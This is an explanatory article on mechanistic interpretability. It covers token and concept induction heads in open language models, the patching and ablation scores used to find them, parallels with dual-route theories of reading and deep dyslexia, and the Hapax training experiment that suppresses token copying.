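# Concept induction heads and the dual-route model of copying in language models

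## How language models copy text, and the two routes in human reading

A language model can repeat earlier text by copying it piece by piece, or by carrying over the meaning of a whole word and then spelling the word out again. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, assign these two routes to different sets of attention heads, the components that move information from one place in a text to another. Token induction heads copy the next piece of text exactly, while concept induction heads copy a word or name as one unit of meaning. Both sets work in parallel on ordinary text, and Feucht and colleagues argue that each can also work without the other. They studied the open models Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

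People can also copy text in two ways. They have to copy a scrambled string such as "oane dnn t ephzawfeew" letter by letter. If the letters spell "the false azure in the windowpane", someone who reads English can memorize a few words at a time and write them down.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

Language models read and write tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build that vocabulary before training with byte-pair encoding, which keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones without regard to meaning. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b receives as n, ort, he and astern. "Hawaii" is two tokens when capitalized and four when lowercase. A word or name split like this, such as the bird name "waxwing" (w, ax and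 wing), is called a multi-token word.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7b). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the earlier layers' results. The vector at one position and one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

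Each layer has two parts, a feed-forward part (the MLP) and a set of attention heads. The MLP works on each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions, and each head does this with two separate groups of weights.

Query and key weights determine where the head reads. At the current position the query weights produce a vector that works like a search term, and at each position the key weights produce a vector that works like a label. The better the search term fits a label, the larger the share of the head's attention that goes to that position. Value and output weights determine what the head writes: they take the hidden state at the chosen position, extract part of it and add that part to the stream at the current position. In symbols, the head's output at position $i$ is

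$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $j$ receives. The query and key weights enter only through $A$, and the value and output weights enter only through the product $W_O W_V$. Two heads can therefore read from the same place and copy quite different things.

The model adds the heads' outputs together, so an experimenter can delete or swap the output of one head without changing the outputs of the others in that layer.

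### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues analyzed small models with two layers of attention and no MLPs, and found pairs of heads that work together to repeat a sequence. Suppose the text runs w, ax, wing, then some other words, then w again. Such a pair continues the text as follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one position back from wherever it stands. At ax it writes into the stream that the preceding token was w. At wing it writes that the preceding token was ax.
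2. In the second layer, at the second w, the induction head produces a query that fits any position whose preceding token was w. The key at ax fits, thanks to the first head.
3. The induction head attends to ax, and its value and output weights raise the probability of ax as the next token.
4. The model writes ax. With ax as the current token, the same search now leads to wing, and the copying runs on from there.

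In an induction head, each token's key describes the token before it. That information has to be in the residual stream before the head can search for it, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. When the search finds no match, the head attends to the first token of the text and has no effect. The head also works on sequences of random tokens repeated several times, which is a hard test because the ordinary statistics of English don't help.

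Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, extended the idea to larger models. Tracing weights through many layers is difficult, so they defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and its output must make that following token more likely. The definition does not specify how a head in a large model does this, and the two-step circuit above may be only part of the mechanism.

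Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text grows longer. Their evidence was causal in small models but mostly correlational in large ones.

Translation shows the limits of the literal copying rule. In French, potatoes are "pommes de terre", which a model may receive as four tokens starting with "p" and "ommes". The English word takes two, "pot" and "atoes". Neither occurs in the French, so there is nothing to copy. Loosening the rule to allow approximate matches, as Olsson and colleagues suggested, helps when one token means roughly the same as another. It doesn't help much here, because neither "ommes" nor "atoes" has a meaning of its own, and four tokens can't be matched one-to-one with two. The whole phrase corresponds to the whole word, so a head that translates by copying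 needs some place in the text where the whole unit is available at once.

### Word meaning at the last token

That place seems to be the last token of the word. A model reads from left to right, so the full name is available only at its end. At "Space", for example, the name could still turn out to be the Space Needle or *Space Jam*.

In their 2024 paper, Feucht and colleagues found a trace of this in information that disappears from a model's hidden states. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read one fact off a hidden state. At each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, one probe predicted the current token and others predicted its neighbors. At most positions, the probes for the current and preceding tokens stayed accurate through the early layers. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped sharply within the first few layers, but it did not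 drop this way at "Star". The same drop occurred at the last tokens of multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles.

The probe's failure suggests that the model overwrites the spelling with something that represents the whole word, but this evidence is indirect because the failure cannot show what replaced the spelling. Feucht and colleagues also tried to list a model's hidden vocabulary by searching for sequences that show erasure. Although erasure is a real pattern on average, it did not reliably identify individual words. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% for Llama-3-8b. In both models, the search missed nearly all of the multi-token words in the articles.

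In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the hidden state at the last token of a word represents the whole word. They fed Llama-2-7b a multi-token word in its normal context and saved the hidden state at the last token. In a new run, they gave the model the instruction "Repeat this word twice" and put the saved vector in place of the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, which it could not have done if the vector held only the last fragment. For 22.6% of the words no layer worked, so either the model never assembles those words or this method can't extract them.

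A control experiment is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the model only detects familiar strings of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues shuffled the fragments of real words into nonwords and tested whether a classifier could use hidden states to distinguish the words from the nonwords. Its accuracy was 89% at the last token, but only 61% at the second-to-last token of longer words, where the string so far is just as familiar.

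### Patching and mean ablation

Kaplan and colleagues moved a vector from one run of the model into another, which is a form of patching. Patching means replacing a component's output in one run with its output from another run to see what changes.

Llama-2-7b has single tokens for both "poor" and "error", but in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split them into po + or and err + or. The model still builds a good representation of "poor". Late in the network, its hidden state has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the state it computes for the intact word. Its representation of "error" is bad, with a similarity of only 0.48. Busigin and Pinter then took the output of the attention heads in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) at "or" in the "poor" run and patched it into the "error" run. This moved the hidden state in the "error" run toward "poor". Both runs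 end in the same token, so the patch must have carried information about the first token. Across 6,409 such pairs, the patch closed 53% of the gap between the unpatched run and a successful one.

Pairs that share their first token, such as "folder" and "food", which both split after "fo", gave the opposite result. Patching the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. It appears that attention brings in the identity of the earlier fragment and the MLP combines it with the fragment already in place.

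Researchers disagree about how the model gets from fragments to a word. Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLPs as retrieving the word from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter gradually turned the MLP's output up from zero to its normal strength and saw the word representation improve smoothly, without a jump, which they take as evidence against a lookup of stored entries. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because Kaplan and colleagues already call their lexicon "soft" and have it combine several vectors for one word. The newer experiments also need a single-token version of each word for comparison, so they leave out words like "waxwing" that are always split into several tokens. On both accounts, the model represents the whole word at its last token early in the network, and later heads can read it there.

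A successful patch shows that a component carries enough information to change the outcome. To test whether the model needs that component, researchers remove it. In mean ablation, they replace a head's output with its average over many unrelated texts. Feucht and colleagues averaged over 1,024 random documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

The induction head at the second w normally makes ax more likely. Mean ablation replaces its output there with its average output over a thousand unrelated documents, which has nothing in particular to do with ax. If the model then fails to write ax, the head was necessary. Setting the output to zero would be cruder, because it would also remove anything the head adds to every text, which later layers may depend on. Mean ablation can mislead if a second head also copies ax, because the model will still write ax and the first head will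 wrongly appear to contribute nothing.

Both methods recur throughout the research on the two routes, with patching also supplying the scores that separate token heads from concept heads.

### Two routes in reading aloud

The name "dual-route" comes from a theory in the psychology of reading, which holds that a reader can turn print into speech in two ways. On the lexical route, the reader recognizes a whole word and retrieves its pronunciation. On the sublexical route, the reader converts letters into sounds by rule and combines them. *Framing effects reveal discrete lexical-semantic and sublexical procedures in reading* explains that, in this theory, the routes run in parallel, but some words need a particular one. Readers need the rules for an invented word like "sploice" because they have no stored pronunciation for it. "Yacht" is an exception to the rules, so its pronunciation has to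 be retrieved. Either route gives the correct pronunciation for most ordinary words.

The dual-route theory has a long-standing rival, the Triangle model. According to *The reading brain*, the Triangle model accounts for the same kinds of data with different connections between spelling, sound and meaning. Feucht and colleagues apply the dual-route theory to language models, with tokens in place of letters.

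Much of the evidence for separate routes comes from people with brain injuries. Marshall and Newcombe (1966), in *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Paralexia*, describe a patient, G.R., who fell from a lorry in 1944, aged twenty, and was shot in the left side of the brain by his own gun. Two decades later his speech was coherent and his non-verbal test scores were average or better, but he misread words. He read CANARY as "parrot", ANTIQUE as "vase", GNOME as "pixie" and COLLEGE as "school . . . not ordinary".

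Marshall and Newcombe gave him roughly two thousand words to read. In a sample of about half of them, he read 45% of the nouns correctly, 16% of the adjectives and 6% of the verbs. He made errors of meaning on 69% of the nouns he misread. He understood that the task was to read, not to free-associate, and he sometimes remarked that an answer was "not quite right".

G.R. did much better on tasks that did not involve reading aloud. He repeated spoken words without error and could copy newspaper paragraphs correctly. But after copying PUT FIVE SHILLINGS ON A GOOD HORSE, he read it back as "Five bob . . . best horse".

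In their 1966 paper, Marshall and Newcombe supposed that G.R. found the right entry in his mental dictionary and then lost part of it on the way to speech, so that with BUSH he kept only the idea of a plant with branches and said "tree". This explanation does not involve two routes. Their 1973 paper sorted acquired reading disorders into three forms, which Lambon Ralph and Ellis (1997), in *"Patterns of paralexia" revisited*, list as surface, deep and visual dyslexia. G.R.'s pattern is deep dyslexia. In surface dyslexia, which is nearly the opposite, the reader depends on sounding words out and has trouble with irregular ones like "yacht".

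Feucht and colleagues simplify when they attribute deep dyslexia to damage to the sublexical route. A reader who had lost only the letter-to-sound rules would fail on "sploice" but should still read CANARY correctly, because the lexical route stores its pronunciation. If a reader says "parrot" instead, something must also have gone wrong in the route through meaning. *Morphosyntactic Skills Influence the Written Decoding Accuracy of Italian Children* accordingly defines deep dyslexia as an impairment of both routes, and *Is there a semantic system for abstract words?* describes an account in which the sound-based route does not work and the semantic route is also damaged at some stage.

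## Finding the two kinds of heads by patching

Researchers can intervene on a language model one head at a time, whereas neuropsychologists have to work with whatever damage an injury causes. Llama-2-7b has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and none is labeled as a token head or a concept head. Feucht and colleagues therefore gave every head two scores. The token copying score measures how much a head helps the model copy the next token of a random sequence. The concept copying score measures how much a head helps the model predict the second token of a multi-token word, based on the head's output before the model reaches the word's first token.

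Both scores come from patching one head's output from a text that contains something to copy into a text that contains nothing to copy.

### The procedure, with "waxwing" as the example

For the concept copying score, the steps are as follows.

1. Build a clean prompt. It begins with 27 random tokens, followed by the word itself as w, ax and wing. After a newline, the same 27 random tokens come again, and then w on its own.
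2. Build a corrupted prompt. Replace all 30 tokens before the newline with new random tokens and leave the rest alone. The text still ends with the 27 random tokens and w, but "waxwing" no longer appears before them.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt and save one head's output at the last of the 27 repeated tokens, right before the final w.
4. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, and at the same position replace that head's output with the saved one.
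5. Go one position further, to the final w, and read off the probability that the next token is ax. Subtract the probability of ax in an unpatched run on the corrupted prompt.

This gives one number for one head and one name. Feucht and colleagues averaged it over 1,024 names and repeated the procedure for every head, which took more than a million patched predictions for Llama-2-7b. The names were two to five tokens long, with each length equally common. Each name of $m$ tokens came after $n = 30 - m$ random tokens, so the text before the newline always had 30 tokens and the positions in the two prompts lined up.

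At the last repeated random token, the two kinds of heads should behave differently. In the clean run, that token has occurred once before, followed by w. A token induction head finds w and makes it more likely. Its output should contain nothing about ax, which is still two steps away. A head that copies the whole word has to copy information equivalent to "waxwing". If the experimenter patches that head's output into the corrupted run, the model can use this information one position later to predict what follows w.

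The score uses the second token because a rise in the probability of w would not separate the two kinds of heads. Copying the token w and copying the bird's name both produce that rise. Feucht and colleagues also calculated the change in w's probability, but set it aside for this reason. They hypothesize that a head carrying the meaning of a word should have information about all of its tokens. In the slides for the talk *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) uses "cardinals" (card and inals) to explain the same search as patching at the same place but looking one token further ahead.

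Both prompts end in w, the name's first token, because a model can often guess the second token of a name from the first. After "Star", "Wars" is a reasonable guess whether or not *Star Wars* appears earlier in the text. The corrupted prompt ends in w both with and without the patch, so the subtraction removes what the model would have guessed anyway. In the clean prompt, the final w doesn't affect the saved output, because the model reads from left to right and computes that output before it reaches w.

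The surrounding tokens are random so that the model can predict the word only from its earlier occurrence after the same sequence, not from grammar or topic. In a paragraph about birds, by contrast, "waxwing" would be more likely even if the model copied nothing.

Feucht and colleagues got these tokens by shuffling the tokens of a random document from the Pile, rather than drawing them straight from the vocabulary. A vocabulary usually contains some undertrained tokens, which appeared rarely or never in training and which the model may handle erratically. Shuffled documents mostly avoid them. The documentation of Penzai, a software library for inspecting neural networks, notes a related problem with Gemma, which was trained on natural text and tends to have trouble with tokens picked uniformly from its vocabulary. Shuffling a real document removes the word order but keeps a mixture of common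 and rare tokens similar to that in the training data.

### The two scores

In symbols, the concept copying score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \left[ P\!\left(c_2 \mid a^{(l,h)}_{\text{clean}} \xrightarrow{\,x'_n\,} p_{\text{corrupt}}\right) - P\!\left(c_2 \mid p_{\text{corrupt}}\right) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of names, $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of names in it, and $c_2$ is the second token of the name $c$. The corrupted prompt is $p_{\text{corrupt}}$, and $a^{(l,h)}_{\text{clean}}$ is the head's output in the clean run. The arrow means that the experimenter inserts this output into the corrupted run at $x'_n$, the last repeated random token. Each $P$ is the probability of $c_2$ at the next position, where the name's first token stands. If ax had a probability of 2% without the patch and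 2.1% with it, "waxwing" would contribute 0.001 to the sum.

For the token copying score, a span of random tokens $r_1 \dots r_m$ takes the place of the name:

$$\text{TokenCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left[ P\!\left(r_1 \mid a^{(l,h)}_{\text{clean}} \xrightarrow{\,x'_n\,} p_{\text{corrupt}}\right) - P\!\left(r_1 \mid p_{\text{corrupt}}\right) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of random spans and $r_1$ is the first token of a span. The prompt contains no meaning for a head to copy, so a high score shows that the head can copy an arbitrary token.

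The token copying score measures the probability at the patched position, so a head can affect it directly. The concept copying score measures the probability one position later, at w. A patched head can affect this score only if an attention head in a later layer moves information from the patched position to w and the remaining layers turn it into a prediction of ax.

Some of the effect can get lost at each of these steps. Also, only one head is patched, so all the other heads in the corrupted run still produce outputs from a text without "waxwing". Concept copying scores are therefore small even for very important heads.

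A head in the last layer always has a concept copying score of zero because no later layer can carry its output to the next position. Heads in the layers just before the last have few chances to affect that position. The token copying score does not limit late heads in this way.

### Scores in four models

The names came from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as "Paul Chambers plays bass". Feucht and colleagues used only the subject of each fact, in this case "Paul Chambers". They scored every head in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

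| Model | Developer | Tokens of training text | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Meta | 2 trillion | negative |
| Llama-3-8b | Meta | more than 15 trillion | none |
| OLMo-2-7b | Allen Institute for AI | 4 trillion | negative |
| Pythia-6.9b | EleutherAI | 0.3 trillion | negative |

The models were trained on amounts of text that differ by a factor of about fifty, so the split between the two scores doesn't depend on one developer's data. But they are all similar in size, and small by 2026 standards.

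Among the 16 highest-scoring heads of each kind, the concept heads cluster in the early-middle layers, while the token heads are more spread out and more often in late layers. In OLMo-2-7b, for example, the top four concept heads are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17, and the top four token heads include one in layer 9 and one in layer 21.

Concept heads are absent from the earliest layers, as expected, since the model needs a few layers to assemble a word at its last token before another head can copy it. Their absence from the last layers is harder to interpret, because the concept copying score can't detect a head in the final layer and probably underrates heads close to it. The method would therefore produce some of this pattern even if there were concept heads in every layer.

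Few heads are near the top of both rankings. For short lists, the two rankings overlap more in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b than in the Llama models. In every model, a few heads appear in the top 64 of both rankings, but this is about what chance would give, since two random lists of 64 heads drawn from 1,024 would share four on average. Two random lists of 16 would share a head only about one time in four.

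Feucht and colleagues also compared the scores across all heads and found the negative or absent correlations shown in the table. They conclude that copying tokens and copying concepts are distinct roles. The correlations support this less strongly than the small overlap between the rankings does, because late heads can score well on token copying but very low on concept copying, which alone lowers the correlation. The rankings are also more directly relevant to the claim, because the later experiments remove or transplant the top-ranked heads.

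Head 14.1 (layer 14, head 1) has the highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b, at 0.0011, about ten times that of the next head. It also ranks first, by a wide margin, among function vector heads, whose output conveys which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate.

### The control with random spans

A head could raise the probability of "ax" without carrying any meaning. It might copy the next two or three tokens, whatever they are, and so help with "waxwing" only because the word is three tokens long.

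To test this, Feucht and colleagues used random spans, as for the token copying score, but measured the probability of the second token $r_2$ one position after the patch, as for the concept copying score. A head that copies lists should do as well with random spans as with names. Some heads did make $r_2$ more likely, but in all four models the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect with names. Feucht and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that concept heads copy meaningful units.

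This evidence is preliminary because names are both more meaningful and more familiar than random spans. The model has seen "Star Wars" many times as a sequence of tokens. A head that copies familiar sequences purely as spelling would do well with names and badly with random spans, and so would a head that carries meaning. The control helps rule out heads that copy any list, but it can't separate these two possibilities. Translation is a better test, since the English spelling of a word is little use for writing it in another language.

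Comparing raw probabilities is also a problem, because the second token of a name is often fairly likely given the first, while the second token of a random span almost never is. If a patch raises the odds of the correct token by a tenth, a token that started at 10% goes up to about 10.9%, and one that started at 0.01% goes up to about 0.011%. The odds rise by the same factor in both cases, but the probability rises almost 900 times more for the token that started at 10%. A threefold difference between names and random spans could therefore come entirely from the starting probabilities.

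Subtracting the unpatched probability removes the model's guess from the score, but the size of that guess still determines how much a patch of a given strength can change the probability. Names whose second token is plausible but uncertain will count most in the average, because the probability can hardly rise when the second token is already nearly certain and barely changes when it is very unlikely.

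The change in log-probability would mostly avoid the problem because it measures the proportional rise, which is nearly the same for the two tokens in the example. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) reuses the patching method with this kind of score.

### Where the scores can mislead

Head 14.1 has the highest score, 0.0011, which means that the patch raises the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point on average. For the next head, the increase is about a hundredth of a point. Small effects are reasonable given how far the signal has to travel, but they make the ranking less certain further down the list. Head 14.1 would surely come first again with a new sample of names, but whether a head ranks 60th or 100th may depend on which names were sampled. A researcher could check this by scoring the heads again on different names and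 comparing the rankings.

The score also checks only the second token of a word, so a head that carried "w" and "ax" but not "wing" would score as well as one that carried all of "waxwing". This isn't a problem for two-token names, where the second token is also the last, but for five-token names it is an assumption that a head that helps with the second token copies the entire name. The attention patterns support this assumption, since concept heads tend to attend to the last token of a word.

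Names may also be poor stand-ins for concepts in general. "Paul Chambers" refers to one man, has no synonyms and looks the same in French, whereas "child" has synonyms and has to be translated by its meaning. Feucht and colleagues could have used ordinary multi-token words, but expected similar results because their earlier work found the same loss of token information at the end of words and of names. That finding is about how a model stores words, though, and a head that copies names well might still copy ordinary words badly. The ablation experiments are better evidence for treating names and ordinary words alike, because removing the heads that score highest on names did a lot of harm to the model's translation of everyday vocabulary.

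The random surroundings also have a drawback. A forum post, *Some common confusion about induction heads*, argues that repeated random tokens leave a head nothing useful to do except induction, so a test on them can't show what the head does in ordinary text. For example, no test on random tokens would reveal that some induction heads also act as translation heads, which Olsson and colleagues had already described. Given the same sentence in several languages, these heads attend to the matching words even where the word order differs.

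The post gives another example from a study of how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences with the right person's name. Four heads in that study rank in the top tenth on two standard random-token tests for induction. In the sentences, two of them act as induction heads and the other two as "name movers", which copy the name into the answer. Similarly, a high token copying score shows that a head can copy arbitrary tokens, but the head may do something else in meaningful text.

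Scoring heads one at a time can also miss some of them. Suppose one head copies "waxwing" and another does so only when the first fails. In the clean run the first head works normally, so the backup head's output contains nothing about "waxwing". Patching that output changes nothing, and the backup head scores zero even though it can copy the word. The method also underrates heads whose effects are too small to matter individually but large when combined. Feucht notes that the concept heads seem to work together, so the later experiments treat the top-k heads as a group.

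Identifying heads individually can miss a large share of a model's copying ability. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped a model's heads by their weights alone, then removed the group that contained most of the known induction heads and measured the effect on the model's ability to copy a repeated random sequence. Five heads previously identified one by one from their behavior accounted for only 60.8% of that ability. The other heads in the group did almost nothing on their own, but they provided redundant mechanisms for copying.

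The group ablation gave similar results in six models, up to Pythia-2.8B in size. In the larger models, the group can include more than half the heads in a layer, and removing that many might do damage unrelated to copying, so the researchers also ran controls that removed other groups matched by layer or by size. The experiment tested token copying, and the share of missed heads could be different for concepts. If a list of top concept heads were incomplete in this way, the model would still translate some of the words after all the listed heads were removed.

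## Where the heads attend and how they develop in training

A patching score depends only on a head's output, so it doesn't show where in the text the information came from. If concept heads copy whole words, they should attend to the last token of each word, where the model represents the whole word. Token heads should attend to the next token to be copied. Feucht and colleagues tested these predictions by measuring attention.

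### Attention to the next token and to the last token

Suppose the input to Llama-2-7b contains "the false azure in the windowpane" twice. The tokenizer splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the current token is the "the" just before the second "windowpane", the top token heads attend to "window" in the first copy, and the top concept heads attend to "ane" in the first copy.

Feucht and colleagues turned this difference into two scores, using prompts much like those for patching. For the last-token matching score, a prompt consists of random tokens, a name, a newline and the same random tokens again. The score is the attention that a head pays from the last repeated token, $x'_n$, to the last token of the name, $c_m$, averaged over many names:

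$$\text{LastTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \tilde{A}^{(l,h)}[x'_n, c_m]$$

For the next-token matching score, a span of random tokens takes the place of the name, and the score is the attention to its first token, $r_1$:

$$\text{NextTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \tilde{A}^{(l,h)}[x'_n, r_1]$$

This second score is the prefix-matching score that Olsson and colleagues used to find induction heads, except for the weighting described below. Every name had at least two tokens, so its last token was never also the next token.

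The tilde on $\tilde{A}$ marks value-weighted attention. A head with nothing to copy often puts most of its attention on the first token of the text, where the vector it reads is so short that it adds almost nothing to the output. Raw attention would make that token look important. Feucht and colleagues therefore multiplied each share of attention by the length of the value vector at that position and rescaled the results to sum to one:

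$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,\lVert W_V x_j \rVert}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,\lVert W_V x_k \rVert}$$

If a head put 80% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector had length 0.1, and 20% on "ane", whose value vector had length 2, weighting by length would change the shares to about 17% and 83%.

In Llama-2-7b, the heads with the highest token copying scores tend to have high next-token matching scores, and the heads with the highest concept copying scores tend to have high last-token matching scores. Across all heads, the correlation is 0.63 for the token scores and 0.44 for the concept scores. Both correlations are statistically significant in all four models. However, with 1,024 heads, a correlation of little more than 0.1 would be significant, and Feucht and colleagues describe the scatterplots as quite noisy.

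The correlation of 0.44 may also depend heavily on head 14.1, whose concept copying score is far above all the others, because an ordinary correlation gives such an outlier a lot of weight. A rank correlation would better summarize the other heads. But some of the noise probably comes from the patching score, which is too low for late heads. The attention score doesn't have this bias, so a late head that attends to the ends of words could have a high attention score and a low patching score.

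Last-token matching scores are lower overall than next-token matching scores. Feucht and colleagues explain that attention can be spread across a word's tokens. "Windowpane", for example, is split into "window", "p" and "ane". The model may already predict the whole word at "p", so a concept head can get some of the word's meaning from that token as well as from "ane", but the score counts only the attention to "ane".

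Some heads attend both to the next token and to the end of the next word. Head 11.2 has the third-highest token copying score in Llama-2-7b, but also has a fairly high last-token matching score and attends to "ane" in the "windowpane" example. Head 13.23 is a concept head with a next-token matching score of about 0.20. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a concept. This is plausible given how the scores are designed. No token in a span of random tokens belongs to a longer word, so the end of the next unit is the next token. Head 13.23 could therefore get both of its scores by always attending to the end of the next unit.

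The ordinary induction circuit doesn't explain how a concept head finds "ane". That circuit would look for a token that came right after "the", which fits "window" but not "ane", because the token before "ane" is "p". The hidden state at "ane" must therefore contain some information about what came before the whole word, but the matching scores don't show how it gets there.

### Heads that change roles during training

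Feucht and colleagues used released checkpoints, copies of each model saved at intervals during training, to trace the copying and matching scores of the top four token heads and the top four concept heads in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token copying scores before they became concept heads, which suggests that concept heads might develop from token heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

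This evidence comes from a handful of heads in one model. The OLMo-2 checkpoints may also start too late to show the beginning of the process. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites estimates that induction heads form after between 64 million and 3 billion tokens of training. The first public checkpoint of the original OLMo models comes at about 4 billion tokens. If the OLMo-2 checkpoints start as late, they can show a token head turning into a concept head, but not whether the head did anything with whole words before that.

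Pythia-6.9b also had far less training than OLMo-2-7b. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two routes may still be "somewhat fused" in Pythia for this reason, though they offer this to explain a different result. It could also be why no clear sequence appears in Pythia's checkpoints.

Function vector heads develop in a similar way. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads, but they never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism, which then replaces it.

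But induction heads often change roles, and the new role is not always more complex. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters each, using ten checkpoints of each model. The first induction heads to form and those present at the end of training overlapped by only about a third of their combined set. In one model, the two strongest early induction heads lost the behavior almost completely. Some former induction heads became attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the text contains, but this does not imply that a head must learn induction to become a sink. Xu did not measure concept copying.

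The OLMo-2 pattern could mean that a head has to learn to copy tokens before it can copy concepts. It could also mean that token copying is easier and reduces the loss sooner, so heads learn it first and some later switch to copying concepts. Checkpoints from ordinary training can't distinguish these explanations, because token heads always form early. Researchers would have to prevent token heads from forming and see whether concept heads still appear.

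### The Hapax experiment

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues came close to doing this in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025), which they revised as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026). They trained a model that got no credit for any token it could have predicted by copying. They call the method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

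In ordinary training, the model predicts every token of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how improbable the model found the correct tokens. Hapax leaves some positions out of the loss. The model still reads the tokens there, but its predictions of them have no effect on the weights. The rule masks a token if the same token has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context window, which holds 2,048 tokens. In symbols, the set of masked positions is

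$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : \text{there is an } i < j \text{ with } (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \,\}$$

and the loss is the average over the set $\mathcal{U}$ of all other positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose a text contains "a waxwing" and later "the waxwing". At the second mention, the token "w" counts toward the loss because it has not followed "the" before. The tokens "ax" and "wing" don't count because an induction head could have copied both.

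Training under this rule penalizes token copying as well as removing the reward for it. If a position counts toward the loss and the preceding token has occurred before, a different token must have followed that earlier occurrence, because otherwise the rule would have masked the position. An induction head that promotes the earlier continuation is therefore wrong every time it affects the loss.

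Concept heads can contribute more under this rule. At the second mention of "waxwing", a token head cannot help predict "w", because "the" was followed by something else earlier or did not occur. A head that copies the whole word could still help, and that would count toward the model's score.

Independent evidence supports the choice to remove repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models on text with different rates of repeated token pairs, keeping the batch size and context length fixed. The more often pairs recurred, the stronger the induction heads became.

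Şahin and colleagues had first tried more direct methods. When they penalized the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by reading from positions one token away. When they reset the weights of induction heads during training, a small model developed about three times as many of them as usual. The first result also shows that matching scores can miss heads that copy, since a head can copy the next token without attending to it.

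### Copying in the Hapax model

Şahin and colleagues trained two models from scratch, each with 1 billion parameters and 128 attention heads, on the same text from the Pile. One used the normal loss and the other used Hapax, which masked 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens (31.7%).

On repeated sequences of random tokens, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, but only one head in the Hapax model did. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model, six in the Hapax model and two in the normal model made the token they attended to less likely, a difference that a penalty on copying should produce.

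Losing nearly a third of the training signal could itself harm a model, so Şahin and colleagues trained a third model as a control, with the same share of positions masked at random. After 5,000 steps, its loss on held-out text was 2.70, close to the normal model's 2.67, while the Hapax model's was 3.76. The Hapax model's higher loss was therefore due to which positions were masked, not how many.

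Some prefix matching remained even though the training discouraged it. Part of it seems to come from a model's initial random weights. Şahin and colleagues took a partly trained normal model in which one layer already had heads that record the preceding token, and patched that layer's output into an untrained model. This raised the untrained model's highest prefix-matching score from 0.076 to 0.122. Models need information about preceding tokens for other purposes, such as assembling words from fragments, and some heads respond to it before any training.

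### Concept scores and few-shot accuracy

Şahin and colleagues then calculated the concept copying score of every head in both models and plotted the scores from highest to lowest. The two curves were similar, so by this measure the Hapax model had about as much concept copying as the normal model, even though it had lost most of its strong token heads.

The similarity between the two models' curves is surprising because the Hapax model never learned from predictions like those in the concept copying score. In the clean prompt, "waxwing" follows the same random tokens both times, so the masking rule would cover "w" and "ax" at the second occurrence. The model's heads must have learned to copy words in other situations, perhaps from words that recur in new contexts. Still, the similar curves show only that the scores are similar in size, which doesn't establish that the high-scoring heads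 do the same work in both models.

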